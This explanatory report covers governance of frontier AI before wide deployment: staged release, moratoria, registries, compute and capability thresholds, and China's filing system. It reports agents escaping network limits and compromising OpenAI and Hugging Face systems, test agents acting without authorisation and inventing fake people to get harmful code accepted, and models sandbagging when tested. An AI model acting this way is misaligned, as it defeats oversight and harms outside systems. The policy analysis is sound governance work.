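# Governing frontier AI capabilities before wide deployment: moratoria, registries and decision rules

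## What can be controlled before a model is widely available

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability level of their time. They write software, work through scientific problems and operate computers with little supervision. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend hundreds of millions of dollars building each one, and until recently the developer alone decided when the public could use a new model. Governments now want a part in that decision, because an ability that helps a security engineer or a biologist can also help an attacker. Much of the resulting regulation is meant to apply before wide deployment, when a capability becomes available to the general public through a free or paid service or as a file that anyone can download.

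Most of the rules address three harms: cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described versions of all three in a September 2026 essay quoted in Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. In a cyberattack, someone uses a model to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The worry about weapons is that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work that normally takes an expert. Several developers could not rule this out in 2025 and added protections before releasing their models.

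Loss of control means that a system operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, judged that the systems of the day lacked the capabilities for this. Events the following summer cast some doubt on that judgement. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents (models equipped with tools and set to pursue a goal) bypassed network restrictions in OpenAI's internal training and security tests between May and July 2026. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. No human directed the individual steps. Engineers noticed odd traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. The incident was a warning rather than a case of loss of control because people eventually stopped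 the agents.

### One model, from training to download

Suppose a company is building a frontier model called Heron. For weeks or months, it runs text, images and other data through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces the weights, an enormous set of numbers that determine how Heron turns an input into an output. A second round of training rewards the answers the company wants and penalises the others. Only the company's own staff can use the unfinished model. The company can stop the run at any moment, and if it rents the chips, so can the firm that provides them. It can also delete the weights, losing only money and time. But as OpenAI found out, the company cannot undo anything the model does to outside systems during training.

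Staff then use Heron inside the company. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they expect the most advanced systems to exist there first. Employees may use a version with fewer restrictions and wider permissions than customers will get, and they may apply it to AI research itself. Only the developer can stop Heron at this stage, since outsiders may not know that it exists. A drug company must send trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, but regulators get no comparable signal when a company uses a model internally, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out. The company can withdraw Heron from its staff in an afternoon, but it will find it much harder to withdraw the code they wrote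 with it or a successor model that Heron helped to train.

Outside testers come next. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the government. Its American counterpart is CAISI, a Commerce Department centre renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Their main tool is the evaluation, a systematic test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give Heron a real program with a hidden flaw and see whether it can break in, or have specialists spend days trying to coax weapons instructions out of it, which the field calls red-teaming. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or danger afterwards. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test. A low score on a dangerous task may therefore mean that Heron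 lacks the ability, or only that the test did not reveal it.

Testers can halt their own tests. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a UK AISI cyber evaluation from the summer of 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions on the open internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented fake people to vouch for harmful code it wanted to slip into an open-source program, but the program's maintainer rejected the code. After detecting unusual data transfers, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. The conditions were artificial, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and the developers' cyber filters were off. But the institute controlled only its own machines. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that independent evaluators can inspect and warn, while the company still decides whether to release the model.

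If the company is cautious, it now opens Heron only to a selected group, in a limited release. OpenAI did this in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, which went first to about 20 partners with the US government's approval, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, citing the news site The Information). Under such an arrangement, either the developer or the government can keep a customer out. A limited release is about as reversible as any outside release can be, because the developer has a short list of users and can close their accounts. The literature calls this structured access, which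 *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as access through a controlled interface that lets the developer enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke permission.

These controls all depend on the weights staying on the developer's servers. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) records that the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman also considers selective access to downloadable files unreliable, because the developer cannot see whom the recipients share them with. Theft would have the same effect as a leak. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

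Before giving outside users access to Heron, the developer adds safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent a capability from being used for harm. Training can make a model refuse certain requests, filters can block dangerous questions or answers, and staff can watch accounts for misuse and close them. The same model can be released with different safeguards, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), but Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards and goes mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. Developers combine several safeguards because each one fails some of the time. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts,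 even though success rates for one common type of attack had been falling.

The first form of wide deployment is public access through a service, which lets anyone with an account use Heron. The company still runs every copy, so it can repair a fault for all users at once, ban an abuser, or shut Heron down. A government with the legal power could order it to do so. Shutting Heron down would only partly undo the launch. Attackers would keep the flaws they had found. Competitors may have collected Heron's answers and trained a smaller model to imitate them, a method called distillation. Bengio and colleagues say this can spread advanced capabilities even from models whose weights stay private. Honest customers will also have built products on Heron and will object to losing it.

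If the developer publishes Heron's weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own or rented computers, change it, and pass it on. The hosted service's filters and account monitoring no longer apply, and a user with some skill can remove the refusals that were trained into the model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take the file down, which stops casual users, but people will still have the copies they stored or posted elsewhere, and the developer cannot fix those copies remotely. The last effective control is therefore the decision whether to upload the weights. There are still good reasons to do so. Researchers can examine an open model far more closely, a hospital can keep its patients' data on its own machines, and groups without hundreds of millions of dollars can adapt the model to a language that large companies neglect.

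Not every model goes through all these stages. The leading American models of November 2026 were never released for download, while other developers publish weights on the first day and skip the reversible stages. A developer that follows the stages in order can learn something at each one while it can still turn back. In 2019, for example, OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, so that it and its partners could study misuse between releases.

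### Five instruments

Governments and companies have a small set of tools for intervening along the way.

- A registry is an official record of models, developers or evaluators. Heron's developer might have to enter the model's name, a contact person and its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it) in a government database. Some registries carry the power to refuse an entry; others only record.
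- Notification is a duty to tell an authority about a model or an incident by a set time, without waiting for permission. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all involve periodic private reports, and Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose what such reports should say about models in internal use.
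- Pre-release review is testing by an outside body before release, whether or not that body can block it. If UK AISI examines Heron for a month and can then only hand over its findings, that counts. A rule that Heron may not launch until an authority agrees is an approval requirement, also called licensing or preclearance.
- A decision rule says in advance which evidence leads to release, limited release, delay or refusal. It usually rests on a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability. For example: if Heron can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software unaided, only vetted security firms may use it.
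- A moratorium, or pause, halts an activity for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. OpenAI briefly stopped training its most capable systems in autumn 2026 and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports.

That September, OpenAI took a narrower step than a moratorium when it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

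These tools differ considerably in strength. An authority with a registry and a notification duty would know about Heron but could not stop its launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control requires more. An identifiable person must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse it, and must have something to lose by failing to do so. If a step is irreversible, they add, control exists only if someone can prevent it. Uploading open weights is irreversible, so by this standard someone must be able to block the upload, and even prompt notification is not enough.

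### Acting before the evidence is in

Waiting to see what Heron does before controlling it risks acting too late. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic account of this problem in a 1980 book. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, in a sentence quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow. In his example, a government could easily have altered the car's design in 1908 but had no way of predicting smog. When the smog became obvious decades later, whole economies depended on cars.

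Heron follows the same pattern, but control drops more sharply at the end. While the weights sit on one company's servers, control is nearly complete, but the only evidence is test results that may be misleading. Once millions of people use the model, the evidence is much better, but withdrawing it is disruptive. If the weights are released openly, withdrawal becomes impossible. Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's version of this problem an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

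The dilemma has often been less severe in practice than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, finds that societies coped well where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. They also coped with nuclear power and aviation, whose dangers are complex but confined to a limited number of places with competent operators. They did worse with newly discovered mechanisms of harm and with diffuse, loosely defined capabilities. Frontier AI has features of both groups. It has familiar software problems that can be patched, but it also carries the unfamiliar risk of loss of control. A model offered only as a service has a single operator, like a power station, whereas everyone who downloads a model and runs it becomes an operator. The article adds that spreading a technology first and cleaning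 up later works only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

Collingridge proposed ways to control technology despite his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people who cite the dilemma tend to neglect them. His remedies include keeping several options open, preferring decisions that can be corrected, and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. Releasing a model to a limited group, then to the public, and only then as open weights roughly follows this advice. It puts the reversible steps first, which does not require a forecast of what Heron will do.

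Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and formerly head of safety at CAISI, wants to go further. In lectures in late 2026, he argued that developers should probably slow down now, until the security, governance and risk management needed to slow down later, when it counts, are in place. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he puts the chance of an AI takeover close to 50% if companies build as fast and as easily as they can. That number is a personal judgement, and many will think it far too high. His argument for preparing early can hold even if the chance is much lower, because a stop mechanism takes time to set up and is useless if it arrives after the decision it should have governed.

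Delaying a model also harms people, although they are harder to identify. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated its cybersecurity risk "Critical". OpenAI says its researchers had already used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities, which Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. They had also used it to help write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The company sent 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers with proposed patches, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. If OpenAI had shelved the model, those flaws would have been left for someone else to find, possibly an attacker.

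The example is a strong argument against banning the development of such a model and a weaker one against restricting its release, because OpenAI says its own researchers found the Firefox flaws, which did not require a public launch. Restricting release denies the model to everyone whose software OpenAI and its vetted customers never look at, such as a small manufacturer or a town hall with one technician. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress take this kind of drawback seriously. They favour preparing for a slowdown but are unsure whether its benefits would outweigh its downsides. They would limit intervention to development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and keep existing capabilities spreading as fast as possible. They also worry that a new regulatory apparatus could concentrate power in a few companies.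 Three years earlier, Solaiman had raised the related objection that closed models let a few wealthy firms control access and so decide who benefits.

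## Which models are covered: compute, capability and company size

Before any of these instruments can apply to Heron, lawmakers have to decide whether it is a covered model, meaning one that falls under a given law, order or policy. Too broad a definition burdens start-ups with paperwork and gives the regulator more reports than it can handle, while too narrow a definition leaves out dangerous models. Lawmakers have mainly tried three kinds of trigger: the amount of computation used in training, the abilities of the finished model, and the size of the company that developed it.

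### Counting operations

Training compute is the easiest of these to pin down. A developer can estimate it before training starts, with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six is a rule of thumb. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program calculates how to correct the model. In designs that leave most parameters idle on any given token, N counts only the active ones.

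Suppose Heron has 100 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold, though users would struggle to tell the two versions apart.

The European Commission (2025) added an annex on such estimates to its guidelines for model providers. In one worked example, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, matching the formula's result. Another example estimates compute from hardware use, with 370,000 hours of chip time yielding 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 490 trillion operations per chip per second. A cloud company can do the hardware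 calculation from its own records, without seeing the customer's data or model design.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act (July 2026 text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*), regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must then test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps to identify which models count as general-purpose, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

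American rules have used a threshold of 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU figure. It comes from Executive Order 14110, since revoked, and remains in California's SB 53. A model with 350 billion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens would just cross it. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming cheap chip rental and excluding staff and experiments. They think the EU wanted to cover the best models of the day, while the US order was meant for models that nobody had yet reported building.

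Neither threshold works well for specialised or modified models. Biological design tools typically need about a hundredth of the compute of a general model, as Heim and Koessler note, so a threshold that excludes ordinary chatbots will also exclude them. A company that adapts someone else's model usually stays outside the EU duties. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the indicative test is whether the adaptation used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, typically takes less than 1%, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and a firm could teach Heron a good deal of virology with that much compute.

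### Why compute lines age

A compute threshold assumes that a certain amount of training compute produces a certain level of ability. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling as researchers find better designs and training methods. If it falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP needs about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The last figure is barely above the EU threshold and far below California's.

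Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses a doubling of efficiency every 16 months, which matches what OpenAI once measured for image recognition but is probably too slow for language models. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. A capability that now takes 10^26 operations to train would fall below the EU's 10^25 threshold in almost four and a half years at the Reason Foundation's rate, about two years if the compute needed fell threefold annually, and less than a year and a half at the fast end of Ho and colleagues' range.

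Leading developers have mostly used these savings for still larger training runs, so their newest models tend to stay above the threshold. As the threshold ages, it first starts to miss capable models from the companies that follow them. It also covers more models that no longer stand out. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU that its developer had officially reported as above 10^25, plus a handful that outsiders believed were above it. By April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross it within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

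Leading developers may also use less training compute for a new model than for an earlier one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, found that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released earlier in 2025. OpenAI had shifted effort from pre-training, the first pass through a huge body of data, to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training program rewards successful attempts. Epoch expected later models to use more compute again, so the drop may have been temporary. Still, a regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would have placed the weaker one higher.

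Reinforcement learning also makes compute harder to count, because the formula above covers only pre-training. Each token a model generates during a reinforcement learning attempt adds about two operations per parameter, even if the developer discards the attempt. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended leaving later training out of the count, since it usually came to around 1% of the total and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. That advice is now outdated. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, and a recital of the EU Act suggests a similarly broad count.

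No such adjustment captures inference compute, the operations a model uses when it answers. A developer can let Heron reason for longer, or run it a hundred times and keep the best answer, and so get more ability from the same weights. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training FLOP when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model uses enough inference compute. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and a hundredfold saving would be remarkable. According to Ansari's survey, neither the EU Act nor the American order sets a threshold for inference compute. Counting training compute also understates what goes into a distilled model, which learns from a larger model's answers, because the count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

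The obvious remedy is to update the compute threshold, which Article 51 lets the Commission do without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that included a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The note also postponed work on the criteria for designating systemic risk by other means, which would have helped with efficient models below the threshold. At the end of July the threshold was still 10^25. California has a slower mechanism. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the legislature removed the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered. A state department now sends the legislature recommendations every year instead.

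It is unclear whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. To keep catching the same ability, a regulator would have to lower it as efficiency improves. But a lower threshold covers universities and small firms, and more of them every year as chips get cheaper. Experience may also show that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, which would be a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that adjusts automatically, set for example at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. This would track the frontier, but a dangerous model would lose coverage as soon as somebody built one with more than ten times its compute.

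### Measuring what a model can do

With a capability threshold, the regulator measures the ability directly, regardless of how the developer produced it. This measurement is much harder because someone has to turn "dangerous" into tasks with a pass mark. For cyberattacks, the test might be how often Heron breaks into a set of realistic systems with certain tools, a time limit and a fixed number of attempts. For biology, it might be how much further a novice gets with Heron than with a search engine. The testers also have to decide whether to turn safeguards off and whether to include the tools that customers will later attach. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would score autonomy separately, on a five-step scale from answering direct prompts to acquiring resources and starting further agents, because a model with modest knowledge can do more damage if it acts alone for days.

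Most errors in this kind of testing make a model look weaker than it is. The first cause is weak elicitation, in which testers do not draw out everything the model can do. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a score a lot. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If UK AISI has a month with Heron and a criminal group has a year, the group may well find abilities that the institute missed.

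The *International AI Safety Report* warned that models can also detect when they are being tested, and they may then deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can do this too. Companies normally want high scores, but if a threshold triggers expensive duties, they have a reason to want low ones, at least on the dangerous tasks. They can choose tests that are unlikely to reveal a dangerous skill, or train a model to do badly on the known questions while keeping the skill.

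If Heron solves nearly every task in a test, the testers learn only the minimum level of its ability. They cannot tell whether it has crossed a threshold set above the hardest available task, so that threshold cannot trigger anything. Experts need months to write and check harder tasks, and a newer model may solve those as well by the time they are ready.

Capability thresholds also apply later than compute thresholds, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The developer can calculate Heron's training compute months ahead, and the regulator can ask for locks on the data centre before the run begins. Capability results arrive during training at the earliest, and perhaps only after staff have started using the model.

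Keeping the test secret solves part of the gaming problem. Executive Order 14409 in the United States relies on a classified benchmark, and secrecy also has a safety benefit because a detailed test of weapons knowledge is partly a guide to weapons. But developers can no longer predict whether their models will be covered. Heron's maker could work out its legal position from a published compute threshold with a simple calculation, whereas under a secret benchmark it may find out only after it has spent the money and has customers waiting. It will also have trouble disputing a result it cannot inspect. A government could reduce these problems by publishing the types of task and the pass mark while keeping the questions secret, or by offering a test on an early version of the model.

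### Company size and cost

Revenue is an even simpler test, because accountants already measure it. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to a developer that has both trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million, but lawmakers raised it in response to opposition. According to Lawfare, developers below the revenue threshold must still publish some basic information about their models. The threshold is meant to spare small firms, which partly addresses the worry that only very large companies can afford to comply. It may also discourage firms from growing past it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes critics' concern about this "regulatory cliff".

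A revenue threshold can miss capable models because it depends on the developer's income. A laboratory with rich investors and no product can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler put at $70 million, before it has any revenue. A developer that gives its weights away may never earn much, although its model is the hardest to recall. Most of SB 53 would not apply to either developer, whatever its model can do.

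The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, sets thresholds for both training cost and revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and an operator offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026. Read literally, the revenue test would leave a serious gap in control before release, because it would exclude a new system with no revenue from the previous year unless regulators treated it as a continuation of an older one.

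The bill also excludes systems that a company does not release, and its definition of an incident excludes structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test and might well not have been covered.

Under a fixed cost threshold, too, the models that escape coverage get stronger every year, and they do so faster than under a fixed compute threshold. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At their 2024 prices, $100 million paid for about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and two years later it would pay for nearly twice as many. More efficient training also gets more capability out of each operation.

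Some regulators count users instead. The EU can consider the number of business and individual users when it designates a model, and *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure this. Counting users suits harms that grow with a model's popularity, such as biased answers, but a model has no outside users to count before release.

### Compute as a first filter

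Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute is a crude measure of risk. More compute lowers a model's prediction errors, fewer errors usually mean more ability, and more ability usually means more risk, but none of these relationships is exact. They argue that compute should only decide which models deserve a closer look. It suits that purpose because it is easy to calculate, known in advance, open to outside checks, and roughly proportional to what the developer can afford, a combination no other measure offers. Capability tests would then determine which restrictions a model needs. Other fields screen in the same way. In the United States, environmental officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then carry out a full risk assessment.

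Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is too unstable to base regulation on. Heim and Koessler answered that she had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds, since the EU and American rules mostly used them to trigger reporting and testing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same two-stage design. Even Ansari, who thinks the current rules miss much of what matters, would keep compute as an initial filter. The disagreement is mainly about whether a regulator can safely ignore models below the threshold.

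*The Closing Window* (2026) states two conditions for a compute threshold to work: advanced models must need large clusters of chips that someone monitors, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Better methods for spreading a training run across many small clusters would undermine the first condition, and rising efficiency is already weakening the second. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which each extra unit of compute adds less and less, so the lead of very large models shrinks and cheap ones nearly catch up. If that happens, no compute threshold will separate dangerous models from the rest for long. Heim and Koessler expected any such change to be gradual, and doubted that training after the main run would let a model skip generations of growth in compute. GPT-5 is some evidence against their view, although it is one case and the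 two models compared were close in age.

If the filter catches a harmless model, testing can show that and the regulator can drop the extra duties. If it misses a dangerous one, no test follows, and the regulator may learn of the mistake from an attack. This is a reason to set the threshold low and to give the regulator a power like the Commission's to add models by name. But a low threshold covers many developers, most of whose models will be harmless, so the duty it triggers has to be light. Heim and Koessler likewise hold that cruder measures should trigger lighter requirements. Under that rule, a regulator could ask the maker of a mid-sized model for a name, a contact and a compute figure, but could hold up its launch for three months only if a capability test had given some reason to.

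## Registries of models, developers and evaluators

A name, a contact and a compute figure are about the least a government can ask of Heron's developer. These answers are useful only if officials keep them in one place and one format, which is what a registry does. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) point out that such records are common in other fields. In the United States, a laboratory that works with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must tell a federal programme which ones it holds and who has access to them. Companies that make or import more than a tonne of a chemical a year in the EU have to register it. Even a basic company register is useful, because each company has to name someone who can accept legal papers if it is sued.

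### What an entry does

In the weakest kind of registry, officials learn that a model exists and whom to contact about it. The developer can launch without filing an entry, though it may have to pay a fine. A stronger law makes entry a condition of launch but requires the registrar to accept any complete form, so a developer can launch the day after filing. If the registrar may refuse the form or delay acting on it, the developer needs permission to launch, and the registry has become an approval requirement. The last two kinds can look identical on paper, because an official can turn the second into the third by asking follow-up questions.

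A registry entry can also create a right, as in the Torrens system of land title, where the registrar's entry itself makes someone the owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) draws on that system in proposing to give AI agents a legal identity through registration. It also cites a Straits Times report that Singapore is assessing whether it needs a national registry of agents.

### Two American proposals

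*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes a registry to show governments who is training the most sophisticated generative models. At the time, officials knew only what companies chose to tell them. The proposal sets the threshold for registration slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the weights or data files. A secure office in the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security department could run the registry.

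Hadfield and colleagues would enforce registration by banning anyone from deploying an unregistered model or using its services. If a bank bought access to Heron while it was unregistered, both the bank and Heron's developer would break the law, so the bank's lawyers would want proof of registration before signing. They attach no safety standards to registration and treat licensing as a possible later step. But their minimum penalty for deceptive disclosure is de-registration, which would force law-abiding customers to stop using Heron. Hadfield and colleagues do not say who would exercise this power to withdraw a model or how a developer could appeal.

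McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, developed the idea in detail a year later. In their example, a model qualifies if its training used at least 10^26 operations or 10^14 tokens, or if it has at least 10^12 active parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens would qualify on data alone, since training it takes 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the compute threshold.

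The threshold drops to 10^23 operations for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber work, and for models that can copy or improve themselves. This lower threshold applies if the training data come mainly from such a field, or if someone has shown that the model makes the field easier to enter. Heron, at 9 × 10^24 operations, would fall below the general thresholds but would have to register once a test showed that it could help a novice break into computer systems.

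The developer would then report:

- its legal name, registration number, address and emergency contact;
- the model's name, version, launch date and status, including whether the developer has recalled it;
- which parts of the model, if any, it has published;
- the number of parameters, the compute used in training and afterwards, the amount, type and origin of the data, the general design and the hardware;
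- the security standards that protect the model;
- the tests it has run, with their results;
- what the model is for, and any other major uses that came up during development;
- how it monitors the model after release, and which findings trigger a response.

Only approved officials could read most of the register, but the public could check whether a given model was on it. Each registered model would have a unique identifier.

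As in the 2023 plan, buyers would do most of the enforcing, with fines set as a share of turnover as a backup. McKernon and colleagues compare buyers to banks, which must verify their customers' identities, and to employers, who must check a worker's right to work. They concede that the duty to check would work best between businesses, and that prosecuting ordinary chatbot users would waste public money.

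The proposal describes its registry as involving no licensing or mandatory standards, on the grounds that AI tests are still too immature to enforce. This is accurate for the registrar's powers, but a developer could not legally give the public access to an unregistered model, so registration is a condition of operating. Any developer can meet that condition by filling in the form truthfully.

When developers should have to register a model is more debatable. Pesticide makers, for example, have to register a product before they manufacture it. McKernon and colleagues settle for registration before public deployment, since early figures are unreliable and many models never launch. They accept that a model can do harm before then and that governments should eventually be able to see what happens during development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were running in OpenAI's internal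 training and tests, so a register of launched models might have had no record of them.

A registry of models also needs a rule for what counts as a new model. GPT-3 was a family of eight models at publication and has since grown to at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group versions into a family and file a full registration only when a new version exceeds the family's best by about 20% in size, compute, data or a dangerous capability. For smaller changes, developers would only have to register the new version's name. To discourage developers from putting all their models in one family, every model in a family would have to meet the requirements triggered by its most capable member.

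The 20% rule has a gap. If each version of Heron used 15% more compute than the last, five updates would double the compute without a full filing. Measuring each increase from the last full entry would close the gap. A separate rule starts a new family after about two years in any case.

### China's filing system

China has gone furthest in practice, though its registry grew out of worries about public opinion. Rules announced in 2021 required providers of certain algorithms to report their name, field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of publication, according to McKernon and colleagues. Measures in force since August 2023 added a second filing for generative AI. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing". A company files its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the central internet regulator, and its generative service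 with the regulator's provincial office.

If Heron's developer wanted to offer a chatbot in Shanghai, it would start with a security assessment. Under a 2024 national technical standard, it would build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them to test the model, and show that 90% of the answers are acceptable. Much of the assessment concerns content, because providers must uphold "core socialist values" and avoid generating banned material, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). The provincial office examines the file before the central regulator completes the filing. A company that only calls a model already on file follows a simpler process and registers with the local office. In either case, the product must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

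China's registry of generative AI services is growing quickly. It held 346 services at the end of March 2025 (China Daily, *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China*, 2025) and 748 at the end of that year (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By 31 October 2026 it held 1,245, plus 955 applications on the lighter route (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. ABC Color cautions that these figures count services, so they don't match the number of models or companies.

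The bulletins list only completed filings, so a refusal rate can't be calculated from them. Delays are easier to see. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that individual guidance had cut the average filing time to two months (*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Apple began submitting parts of Apple Intelligence, its generative AI service, in early 2025, but the authorities suspended the review that June and did not clear the iPhone version until July 2026 (Sostav, *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*). Registration for tablets and laptops followed in November, and Chinese users were due to get the features in December (*Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator*, 2026).

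A regulator that can suspend a filing for a year effectively has the power to refuse it, whatever the law calls that power. Apple's case may be a poor guide to how the regulator treats a start-up in Hangzhou, however, because Apple is a foreign company involved in a trade dispute.

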